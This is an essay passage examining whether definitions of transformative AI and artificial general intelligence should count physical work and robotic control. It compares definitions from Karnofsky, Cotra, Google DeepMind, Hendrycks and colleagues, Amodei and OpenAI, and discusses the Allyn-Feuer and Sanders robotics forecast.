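# Does Transformative AI Need a Body? Robotics in the Definitions of Transformative and General AI

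## What "transformative", "general" and "embodied" mean

Transformative AI (TAI) and artificial general intelligence (AGI) are the two most common names for the advanced AI that companies hope to build and governments worry about. TAI is defined by its effect, a change in society comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AGI is defined by its abilities, which roughly match people's across a wide range of tasks. Neither term has a settled definition, and people disagree about, among other things, whether to include physical work. Some definitions have a physical requirement, a clause that requires the AI to do physical work or control a robot. Cognitive-only definitions count mental tasks and leave out motor skill and touch.

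Suppose a company builds a system that does any desk job at the level of an expert, including drafting contracts, writing software, auditing accounts and planning experiments. It has no arms, and it could not pick up a cup even if someone connected it to a robot. Science Friday's *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025) opens with a description of AGI by Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". The desk system is AGI by that description, but it fails the "coffee test", often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Whether the system is transformative depends on what happens once people put it to work, so nobody could tell by inspecting it. Two people could therefore agree on everything the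 system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI and whether it is transformative.

### Transformative AI

Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI (TAI) for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He defined it as AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers tended to take this to mean something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. Muehlhauser corrected this reading in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* with a chart of six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the original industrial revolution is far larger than any other on the chart, including those during the Black Death and both world wars.

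Since a comparison with the industrial revolution leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed version. AI counts as transformative if it fits any one of these descriptions:

- It can perform all the functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide "and/or over 50% of total world wages".
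- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

None of this mentions a body, but some of it depends on physical work. A system without hands would struggle to cover most of the world's full-time jobs, because so many people farm, build, clean and assemble things for a living. It would do better on wages, since pay is concentrated in rich countries, where more of the work happens at desks, and the "and/or" means that wages alone are enough. Under the description about scientists, if the new technology requires lab work, a desk system would need a human technician and would no longer be unaided. Yet one of Karnofsky's illustrations of TAI is a system that reads the literature, generates hypotheses and *designs* experiments, and thereby speeds up science on a historic scale. That system might well miss the detailed description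 and still satisfy the rough one. Karnofsky allows for this, saying that neither version strictly implies the other and that TAI may lack many human abilities.

Later writers replaced the historical comparison with a growth rate. Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, reasoned that growth in gross world product (the total output of all countries) rose about tenfold over the industrial revolution, from around 0.1% a year before 1700 to around 1% after 1850. The world economy now grows at 2–3% a year, so a second tenfold acceleration would mean 20–30%. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* takes this figure from Cotra's work. The economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth and in under four at 20%. Cotra's definition concerns software and assumes that people use it wherever that would be profitable, so slow adoption does not disqualify a system.

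Economists have since proposed a lower bar. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) uses growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labor and capital do not explain. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the paper counts AI as transformative if it raises this growth to at least three to five times its historical average. If the average were 1% a year, growth of 3% a year would be enough.

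Some writers define transformative AI (TAI) by ability rather than effect. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines it as a suite of algorithms that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. This is a very demanding standard, since "every" includes roofing and nursing. The desk system fails it because it can't handle the cup. Defining TAI this way also loses one of the term's original attractions, which was to avoid implying that the systems most worth worrying about are humanlike or very general. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) observes that terms like "AGI" and "human-level AI" do imply this. The same paper sorts transformative AI into levels by how much society changes, which leaves room for a narrow or bodiless system that changes society drastically.

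### Bodies and the control of bodies

Embodiment means having a body, with sensors and actuators (motors and other parts that produce movement), through which a system perceives and acts on the physical world. The body need not look human, and some cases are hard to classify. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that researchers also apply "embodied AI" to agents that act only in simulated rooms. It also describes a learned controller that shapes the plasma inside an experimental fusion reactor. The controller acts on the physical world through the reactor's magnets, but few people would call it a robot. A definition that includes "physical work" can therefore leave it unclear whether a system that runs a laboratory's existing equipment over a network has done any.

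Robotic control means turning goals and sensor readings into movements of a machine, moment by moment. *Physical AI* gives the example of an AI system that may correctly explain how to pick up a glass but be unable to estimate its mass, grip it stably, detect the start of a slip or adjust the force of its fingers. Timing matters as much as knowledge, because a model that computes a movement in 5 milliseconds can still produce a useless one if the observation it relies on waited in a queue for 100 milliseconds.

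Control depends partly on proprioception, the sensing of the position, movement and load of one's own body parts. People use it to touch their noses with their eyes shut. The XHAND 1, a robotic hand made by RobotEra, has a crude version that reports the positions of its joints and the current in its motors. The current gives some idea of effort but does not show where an object touches a finger. The hand needs tactile sensors for that, and they are an optional extra.

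### How definitions of AGI lost the physical world

Early forecasters assumed that an intelligent machine would be able to do physical tasks. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* cites this forecast and an account of the later history by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. According to Mitchell, the term "AGI" caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, where IBM's Deep Blue had just beaten Garry Kasparov. They wanted to return to the original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines.

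In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec described what people now call Moravec's paradox, that tasks that are easy for humans tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa. Computers did complex mathematics early on, while most robots could not fold laundry or turn a doorknob. Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been refining perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people use these skills without conscious effort and don't notice how difficult they are until they try to program them. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and feels like work, but how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it takes.

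On Mitchell's account, once it was obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle objects, the common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Mitchell does not think much of the result. ChatGPT is not going to fix your plumbing or reroof your house, Mitchell told Science Friday, and the companies leave such jobs out by way of the word "cognitive". (Mitchell pinned that word on OpenAI. It is in Hassabis's description; OpenAI's charter has "most economically valuable work", with no such limit.)

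Karnofsky's 2016 post quotes Wikipedia's definition of AGI at the time, a machine that could perform "any intellectual task that a human being can". The narrower definition was therefore in general circulation six years before ChatGPT, which is evidence against the simplest version of the suspicion that companies narrowed it to fit the chatbots they were selling. Definitions that covered physical work were also in use. The same post quotes one of "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and many professions are manual. Mitchell's view that robots' failures caused the cognitive definition to prevail is plausible, but a researcher might also leave out robots simply because software is easier to test.

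The narrowing has continued. A 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind grades systems on "nonphysical tasks". In February 2026 the philosophers and scientists Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they weigh evidence in tiers, from adequate conversation through olympiad medals and PhD-level problem solving to revolutionary discoveries. None of those tiers involves handling physical objects. Mitchell's objection to such lists extends beyond their omission of physical tasks such as plumbing. The Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* reports that a working group Mitchell convened with the neuroscientist John Krakauer discussed the complaint that AI companies treat intelligence as a collection of small tasks and so capture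 only a small part of what natural minds do. Adding robot tasks to the collection would not answer that complaint.

Moravec's paradox still holds, but less strongly than it did. Physical Intelligence, which builds general-purpose models for robots, paraphrased the paradox when it introduced its first such model, saying that winning at chess or discovering a drug is "easy" for AI, while folding a shirt is among the hardest engineering problems anyone has conceived. By October 2026 Physical Intelligence was offering its latest models to outside customers, who can adapt them to their own robots. A competitor, Generalist, says its GEN-1 model of April 2026 is approaching what real deployment demands, including 99% reliability on a range of tasks. This progress weakens the old reason for leaving robots out of the definition, which was that they would never be any good.

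"AGI" is now widely taken to mean desk work, so people who care about robots have begun to say "physical AGI". The founders of Dyna Robotics were using the phrase in September 2025, when The Robot Report quoted one of them calling it the company's ultimate goal and "not far off". Generalist raised $400 million in June 2026 to build it. *Physical AI* defines physical AGI as a system that combines broad understanding, learning and reasoning with reliable physical action, and that solves unfamiliar real-world problems in many domains about as well as capable humans. However many skills the system has rehearsed, it must learn new ones when those fail, without engineers redesigning it for each task.

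The table sets ten definitions side by side.

| Definition | What it measures | Does physical work count? |
|---|---|---|
| TAI, Karnofsky, rough version | Effect after deployment: a historic transition | Only if the transition needs it |
| TAI, Karnofsky, jobs and wages | Ability, weighted by jobs or pay | Yes, but desk work might suffice on pay |
| TAI, Cotra | Economic effect if deployed wherever profitable: 20–30% growth | Only through output |
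| TAI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Economic effect: productivity growth | Only through productivity |
| TAI, *The Economics of p(doom)* | Ability at every valuable task | Yes |
| High-level machine intelligence, quoted by Karnofsky | Ability in most professions | Yes, in manual professions |
| Superintelligence, Nick Bostrom, quoted by Karnofsky | Ability: cognitive performance far above human | No |
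| AGI, Hassabis | Ability at cognitive tasks | No |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter | Ability at most valuable work | Not excluded |
| Physical AGI, *Physical AI* | Ability, including physical action | Yes |

### Three senses of "necessary"

People who argue about whether advanced AI "needs a body" are often arguing about different things. There are at least three separate questions:

- Is a body part of what the term means? This is a choice about words, and a choice can be more or less useful but not false.
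- Does a system need a body to become intelligent in the first place? This is a factual question about how minds and models learn.
- Does AI need bodies to bring about the effects people expect of it? This one is mostly about economics and engineering.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not commit anyone to answering yes to the others. Someone could believe that a mind has to develop in a body and still call a copy of that mind running on a server "AGI". Generalist's funding announcement ends by claiming that general intelligence "will be born from the physical world", which is a claim about where intelligence comes from. The company gives no argument for it there, and its business does not depend on it, because robots could still be useful even if a purely digital system reached general intelligence first.

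Some economists leave robots out of their description of TAI but consider the physical world when they discuss its effects. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe TAI as a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. They mean millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest people in virtually all *cognitive* domains, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human. They asked the contributors to their 2025 conference to assume that such systems exist and to work out what follows. Summarizing the contribution of the economist Ben Jones, they report that even unlimited AI intelligence would not make innovation arbitrarily fast, because physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption all take time.

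That is weaker than saying the effects *require* robots. Slow experiments limit how fast the geniuses in the data center can make progress, but still allow a good deal of it. People can also run the experiments, as they do today. The effects require robots only if they have to happen without people, as with self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to maintain and copy themselves if all humans died.

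## The case for defining general AI by cognition alone

The argument for leaving the body out starts from the ordinary meaning of "intelligence". People who become paralyzed are no less intelligent than before, and a new gripper doesn't make a robot smarter. If "intelligence" means the same thing in "artificial general intelligence", the definition should depend only on cognitive abilities.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) use examples to argue that intelligence doesn't require a body. People would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and was no less intelligent for it. On this view, critics who demand a body are holding AI to a standard they apply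 to nothing else. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues also deny that general intelligence has to cover every ability. An octopus can control eight arms independently and humans can't, but nobody concludes that human intelligence isn't general.

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, calls this reply poor. The writer doesn't think bodies are special in themselves, but suspects that general intelligence requires getting feedback from one's environment and adapting to it. That is a fair objection to one of the article's examples, an entity that answers every question accurately and never acts, because accurate answers alone don't show that it can learn from a mistake. But it is a weak argument for bodies, because a program that runs its own code gets feedback from error messages, and the alien gets it by radio.

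The examples are also weak because they concern muscles more than the control of muscles. A person with a severed spinal cord has lost the link between brain and legs but still has the parts of the brain that plan a step. An AI system that couldn't pick up a cup even with a robot arm, by contrast, lacks a skill. A better gripper wouldn't make the system smarter, but better control of the same gripper might, because working out how hard to squeeze is a computation whether a brain or a chip does it. Advocates of a cognitive-only definition therefore have to explain why this computation doesn't count as cognition, which is harder than explaining why hands don't.

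### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

In *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper that grades AI on non-physical tasks, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine existing definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. The third principle is that a definition should cover cognitive tasks and "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. They say that physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI.

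Morris and colleagues give two modest reasons for this. Most definitions already focused on cognitive tasks, and robots seemed to be lagging behind other kinds of AI. These reasons describe how the term was used and the state of technology in 2023, and neither would persuade someone who thinks a general intelligence should be able to do physical tasks such as cooking. One of the nine definitions came from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had proposed five tests of AGI, including working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Morris and colleagues observe that this test needs a robot and that most of the others do not.

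Morris and colleagues' first principle, that a definition should look at what a system can do and not at how it does it, supports their position better. It rules out requiring a body merely because humans think with one. It also makes sense of their caveat that a system may need a body to acquire the knowledge of the world that some cognitive tasks depend on. If so, developers would have to use robots to build AGI, but the finished system would not need a robot to qualify.

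Their grading scheme has two dimensions, performance and generality. A "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. The comparison group includes only people who have the relevant skill, which for English writing means adults who are literate and fluent in English.

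"Levels of AGI" rates a system's generality as either narrow or general, and "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper says that physical ability adds generality, but its scheme has no way to record the addition. A system that matched skilled adults at desk work would be rated a Competent AGI whether or not it could also do physical work such as cooking.

### A score for the mind

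*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) gives a more detailed cognitive-only definition. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues adapt the tests psychologists give to people. They divide cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 points is an AGI.

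| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are out of date because newer models have replaced both systems, but the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed only these two in August 2026.

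People who leave the body out of the definition still disagree about which systems qualify. Chen and colleagues think AI already has general intelligence. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, notes that even the 2025 update of the Google DeepMind paper put AI at the "emerging" level, one below "Competent". GPT-5 got a little over halfway on the ten-ability score. Its worst result was a zero for long-term memory storage, because it could not keep learning from experience, a problem unrelated to robotics.

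Hendrycks and colleagues say they deliberately left out motor skills and touch because they want to test what a mind can do, not how good its "actuators or sensors" are. They still test knowledge of the physical world. A system has to know what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, judge whether the events in a video are physically possible, and pick the path a zipper should follow to close a suitcase, though it does not have to close the suitcase itself.

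That sounds like a clean division, but the tests don't quite follow it. One of the speed tests is "pointer fluency", in which the system uses a mouse to draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds. Two others measure reaction time. Three of the ten points for auditory processing are for the system's voice, including whether it sounds natural and not robotic. A voice is surely an actuator if anything is, and seeing and hearing depend on sensors just as touch does. Reaction time has a better claim to its place, since psychologists treat the speed of simple decisions as an ability in its own right. (GPT-5 got two of the three points for voice and none for reaction time or the pointer.)

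A system can take all the included tests through a computer with a camera, a microphone, a speaker and a mouse. In practice, then, the definition separates what people can do at a computer from what they can't. This distinction is useful because a great deal of work happens at computers and testers can run the tests cheaply, but it is not the same as the distinction between a mind and its instruments.

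### What the theory of human abilities includes

Hendrycks and colleagues take their ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which they call the most empirically validated model of human cognition. It is based largely on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory sorts abilities into narrow ones, such as scanning a maze for a path, and broad ones, such as visual processing. Many versions also put a single general ability above the broad ones.

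If CHC covered only the ten abilities, the omission of physical skill would follow from the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues rather encourage this reading when they discuss the limits of their definition, since they attribute "kinesthetic abilities" to a rival framework, Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences. But CHC has them too. Procopio, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *The genetics of specific cognitive abilities*, work with a version that has 16 broad abilities. Four of them are physical:

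- tactile abilities, which concern touch;
- kinesthetic abilities, which are close to proprioception;
- psychomotor abilities, such as dexterity and coordination;
- psychomotor speed, the speed of bodily movement.

In this version, touch belongs to the same group as vision, hearing and smell. The psychologist Raymond Cattell, the first C in the name, grouped the senses similarly. McGrew (2023) explains in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* that Cattell separated a few general capacities, such as reasoning and memory, from "provincial powers" tied to movement and to particular senses, including vision, hearing and touch. Cattell's scheme could justify dropping every sense or none, but it gives no reason to keep sight and hearing while dropping touch.

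The physical abilities have a weaker position in the theory than the others. Draheim, Sibley and colleagues (2025) trace how they were added in *High-stakes psychomotor ability assessment*, a study of tests for US Navy pilots. John Carroll's original model had no psychomotor ability. Later revisions added the speed of finger and limb movements, and then a separate ability for skills such as finger dexterity, steadiness and the coordination of several limbs. Some psychologists still regard these abilities as little more than hand–eye coordination, largely independent of cognition. Others reply that nobody can study movement apart from the senses that guide it, so it must be cognitive to some degree.

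Research on the physical abilities is also thin. Procopio and colleagues gathered 747,567 comparisons of twins from 77 publications and found none for five of the 16 broad abilities, including all four physical ones. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* describes a more recent version of the list with 17 broad abilities, three of which, including touch, remain unconfirmed. Psychologists often use only part of the list. For example, *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, a 2026 meta-analysis, uses nine of the 17.

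The results of the Navy's tests can support either side. Draheim and colleagues had 146 flight students and 119 sailors use a throttle and stick to track moving airplanes on a screen, six times over two days. People improved a great deal and were still improving on the sixth attempt, which makes the task look more like a trained skill than a fixed capacity of the mind. But the scores correlated with the students' later results in flight training, and earlier studies had found that adding psychomotor tests to other cognitive tests improved predictions of success at flight school. The other tests evidently miss something that matters for flying a plane, and people disagree about whether it is part of intelligence.

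So the theory permits leaving out physical abilities but doesn't require it. McGrew calls CHC a "big tent" for several overlapping theories, and says that Cattell, Horn and Carroll never formally agreed on one. McGrew also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, and had earlier argued for including psychomotor abilities in CHC, so the omission was almost certainly deliberate and made for the reason the paper gives.

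Excluding physical abilities makes a large difference to the score. If the definition also included touch, kinesthetic abilities and psychomotor abilities, each with the same weight as the existing ten, a system with no body could score at most 77%, because it would get zero on three of the 13 abilities. GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 44%.

An advocate of the cognitive definition could count this in its favor, because the zero for touch would show only that nobody had given the model a hand, and a measure of intelligence should not depend on that. But testers could connect every system to the same robot and compare how well each one used it. This would measure control while holding the hardware constant, so the argument about grippers gives no reason to leave control out.

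### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes a "powerful AI" that has no body but can act on the physical world. It has every interface available to a person who works remotely, including text, audio, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. It uses them to order materials, give people instructions and direct experiments, all with more skill than the most capable humans, and it can work on its own for days or weeks. It can also control existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design new ones for its own use. The sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), repeats this description.

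The most practical version of the cognitive position is that an AI without hands could get physical work done by directing people or machines. For example, an AI that plans an experiment and sends the steps to an automated laboratory needs no motor skills, because the laboratory's own software turns each step into movements.

But "control" could also mean the more demanding task of steering robots from a distance, which engineers call teleoperation. People sometimes do this as remote work, and Amodei's definition covers any "remote operations" that the interface allows. Read literally, the definition requires powerful AI to steer a robot arm better than the best human operator, so a system that excelled at desk work but could not get a robot to pick up a cup would not qualify. Amodei probably did not intend this, since the essays' examples are mostly about giving orders and running experiments.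 Still, it is hard to keep robotic control out of a definition based on computer use, because a computer can operate a robot.

### What the definition concedes

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, objects that cognitive-only definitions exclude too much from the start. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy recalled that in OpenAI's early days AGI meant a system that could do any economically valuable task at least as well as a human. People now exclude all physical tasks without much comment, which Karpathy called "a pretty major concession". Karpathy guessed that only 10% to 20% of the economy is pure knowledge work, the kind someone could do from home.

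That would still be worth a few trillion dollars a year in the United States alone, as Karpathy pointed out. But if the guess is roughly right, desk work probably accounts for well short of half the world's wages, the threshold in Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI. Karpathy admitted he didn't know the numbers, and the share depends on how one counts jobs that mix desk work with physical work. A system could take over the desk part of a nurse's job, for example, without being able to do the rest.

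The reply is that measuring ability is different from predicting automation, as Hendrycks and colleagues say. They define "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and they say that their score does not directly predict automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They also point out that economic value is a poor sign of intelligence, since the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being intelligent.

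One of Karpathy's examples supports them. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would lose their jobs to AI because computers were getting so good at reading images. Computers did become very good at it, but the number of radiologists has kept growing. Karpathy attributes this to how messy the job is, since it involves dealing with patients and much else besides reading scans. Measuring how well computers read scans did not predict what would happen to radiologists, so a score for general cognition is unlikely to predict what will happen to the whole economy, and adding a test of dexterity would not fix that.

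The reply works for the few people who treat "AGI" purely as a measurement. Morris and colleagues say that the concept matters partly because of what it implies about replacing workers, and that reaching Competent AGI "may precipitate rapid societal change". They may be right, but their definition does not establish this, because a system can be Competent AGI without being able to do any physical work. The prediction also assumes that cognitive work alone is enough to change society quickly, which is an economic claim that no cognitive test can settle.

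## The case for counting physical work

Most paid work requires physical labor, or at least someone's physical presence. Anyone who uses "AGI" or "transformative AI" to mean AI that transforms the economy therefore has a reason to count physical work. Suppose AI wrote every contract and audited every account, while people went on growing food, pouring concrete and lifting patients out of bed as before. Many desk workers would lose their jobs, but most of the economy would look much the same.

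This argument applies only to some definitions. Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI (TAI) and Cotra's growth rate define TAI by its effect, so neither needs a physical requirement. If AI pushed growth to 20% a year through desk work alone, it would count as TAI. A physical requirement matters more in definitions that describe what a system can do and use that as a proxy for an economic effect, such as OpenAI's definition of AGI and a definition Open Philanthropy wrote for an essay contest in 2023.

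### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's April 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It mentions neither intelligence nor cognition. Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, so they count. The only allowance is the word "most", which lets a system fail at some jobs.

Readers tended to take OpenAI's definition of AGI as a claim about intelligence, even though it refers to work. The Next Web quoted the definition in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), then explained that OpenAI wanted to make machines smarter than people. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that put less weight on AGI. heise online reported on them in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) and paraphrased the old charter's AGI as surpassing humans "in many aspects",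 which omits both the reference to work and the word "most".

OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* is just as loose, describing AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system that could do any desk job but couldn't pick up a cup might well fit that description while being useless in most occupations. So when Melanie Mitchell mistakenly attributed the word "cognitive" to OpenAI, she was close to how people, including OpenAI, talk about AGI.

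Even on a literal reading, whether a system can do "most" work can depend on whether we count jobs, tasks, hours or pay, and whether we count in the United States or worldwide. The charter also doesn't mention cost, so a system that did every job better than people but at a thousand times the price would qualify as AGI even though hardly anyone would use it.

### A $25-an-hour AGI with no body

Open Philanthropy's contest definition does include cost. It covers AI that developers can train, quickly and at a reasonable price, to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" for about what people charge, or less. The contest judges' estimates of the chance of such AI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put it at 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was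 an engineer at OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity.

They call AI that meets the contest's definition "transformative AGI", to distinguish it from AGI that is merely as clever as people. They set the price limit at $25 an hour, which has to cover computation, a share of the training cost and, where a job needs one, a robot body. They meant this limit to be generous, since about 90% of the world's workers earn less, but the standard is still demanding. An AGI that wrote well-cited scientific papers and advised governments would not meet it if it cost too much to run, nor would robots that could do most manual jobs but cost more than low-paid workers.

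Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that robots belong in the definition by imagining a human-level AGI that costs $25 an hour and runs only in the cloud. It could take over some jobs driving heavy machinery, but otherwise it would compete only for the small minority of jobs that are entirely electronic and pay more than $25 an hour. They don't expect new uses to add much either. People can already hire a personal assistant for $25 an hour or less, and a human assistant can also run errands, yet most people can't afford one or don't bother to hire one.

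Much of this argument depends on the AGI's price and has little to do with whether it has a body. At $25 an hour, it would be too expensive to replace 90% of workers even if it could do physical work. At $2 an hour, it would undercut many people who work at computers, and many households that would never hire a human assistant might pay for it. The contest's definition allows for human cost *or less*, and there is no obvious reason for the price to stop falling at $25. Comparing the AGI with existing jobs also overlooks the value of research, where one good result can be worth far more than the wages of whoever produced it.

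But an AGI without a body could not lay a brick, even if it cost nothing to use. How much this matters depends on how much of the economy's work is physical, and on how far extra desk work can make up for a shortage of physical work.

### Forty million robots a year

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also work out what sort of robots transformative AGI would need. They split the $25 into $15 for computation and $10 for the body. Then they look at how long machines last. A long-haul truck runs for about 12,000 hours, and a computer-controlled milling machine for about 30,000 before nearly everything except its iron frame needs replacing. They assume 20,000 hours for a robot, so at $10 an hour each robot can cost up to $200,000. (The sum leaves out repairs, electricity and interest, so the true limit would be lower.)

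In 2023 that price seemed achievable. Boston Dynamics was selling its four-legged robot, Spot, for $75,000. Its humanoid, Atlas, had about three times Spot's size and number of joints, which suggested a price of around $200,000, though Atlas didn't have hands good enough for most jobs. Tesla thought it might eventually sell its own humanoid, with hands, for as little as $20,000.

They were more worried about the number of robots needed. Suppose AI does the work of 10% of the world's workers, or 500 million people working 2,000 hours a year. That is a trillion hours, and if 80% of that work needs a robot, robots have to supply 800 billion hours a year. If each robot lasts 20,000 hours, factories have to build 40 million a year just to replace those that wear out. At the price limit of $200,000 each, the replacements would cost $8 trillion a year. If robots wore out after 10,000 hours, as many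 tractors do, the price limit would fall to $100,000 and factories would have to build 80 million a year.

Tesla took 13 years from the launch of its first car to reach a million cars a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders nevertheless gave a 60% chance that robots would be good, cheap and plentiful enough by 2043.

The contest's definition concerns what AI *can be trained* to do, which a few hundred robots could demonstrate, and it doesn't mention millions of them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders read it as requiring deployment at scale, because the contest was about existential risk and some of the risks they had in mind arise only when AI does ordinary work in bulk. Their reading makes the definition depend partly on AI's effects as well as its abilities, and the requirement of 40 million robots a year comes from those effects.

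### Multiplying ten steps

Robots are one of ten steps in the forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, then multiply the ten estimates. The last column of the table shows the overall probability with one step at a time set to 100%.

| Step, by 2043 | Their estimate | Total if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 0.67% |
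| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 1.0% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 2.5% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 0.67% |
| Enough chips and electric power | 46% | 0.87% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.57% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.44% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.57% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.44% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 0.42% |
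| **All ten steps** | **0.4%** | |

They invite readers who think robots are unnecessary to set that step to 100%, which raises the total from 0.4% to about 0.67%. A reader who accepts the other nine numbers therefore still gets a total below 1%. The forecast is low mainly for other reasons, above all the cost of computation.

But changing only the robot step probably understates how much bodies matter to the forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders support their 60% estimate for algorithms with four problems that AI had not yet solved. Three involve moving a body (walking, driving, and simulating the crawl of a tiny worm), and the fourth is radiology. The step about fast learning partly concerns skills that take people years of practice. Someone who dropped physical work from the definition might reasonably raise both estimates. Setting both to 100%, along with the robot step, gives a total of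 2.8%. Setting the running-cost step to 100% too raises the total to 17%. The remaining doubt is about chips, power, regulation, wars and other disruptions.

The obvious objection is that multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a small one. Ten steps with a 90% chance each have a joint chance of only 35%, and at 80% each it is 11%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Dividing an event into enough stages makes it look unlikely, even if it has already happened. People who reason this way can overlook other routes to the same outcome and forget that success at an early stage often makes later ones easier.

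Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection, and admit that this kind of calculation is "almost fated to produce low odds". They reply that their steps are generic enough to cover many routes to AGI, and that each estimate assumes the earlier steps succeeded. For example, they say they would have given a much lower chance of enough chips in a world not on course for AGI. They also count a disaster only if it delays AGI past 2043. They put the chance of a severe depression at 10% and assume that half of such depressions would cause that much delay, which gives the 95%.

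The reply is correct that multiplying conditional probabilities is legitimate and that a low answer is no evidence of a mistake. It is harder to tell whether they went far enough in imagining the world in which each step takes place. By the robot step, that world already has AGI that learns faster than people and works for under $25 an hour. Their summary says AGI would probably speed up robotics, but they justify the 60% with the past twenty years of progress and Tesla's estimates of price and scale, all of which predate AGI. If AIs doing research could design much better robots and factories, as many who expect an explosion of automated research believe, 60% is too low. The date AGI arrives also matters, because AGI built in 2030 would have 13 years to work on robots, compared with one year for AGI built in 2042.

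### How much work people can do from home

The 2043 forecast barely covers what an AI without a body could do for the economy. Knowing how much work people can do remotely, using only a computer and an internet connection, helps answer that question.

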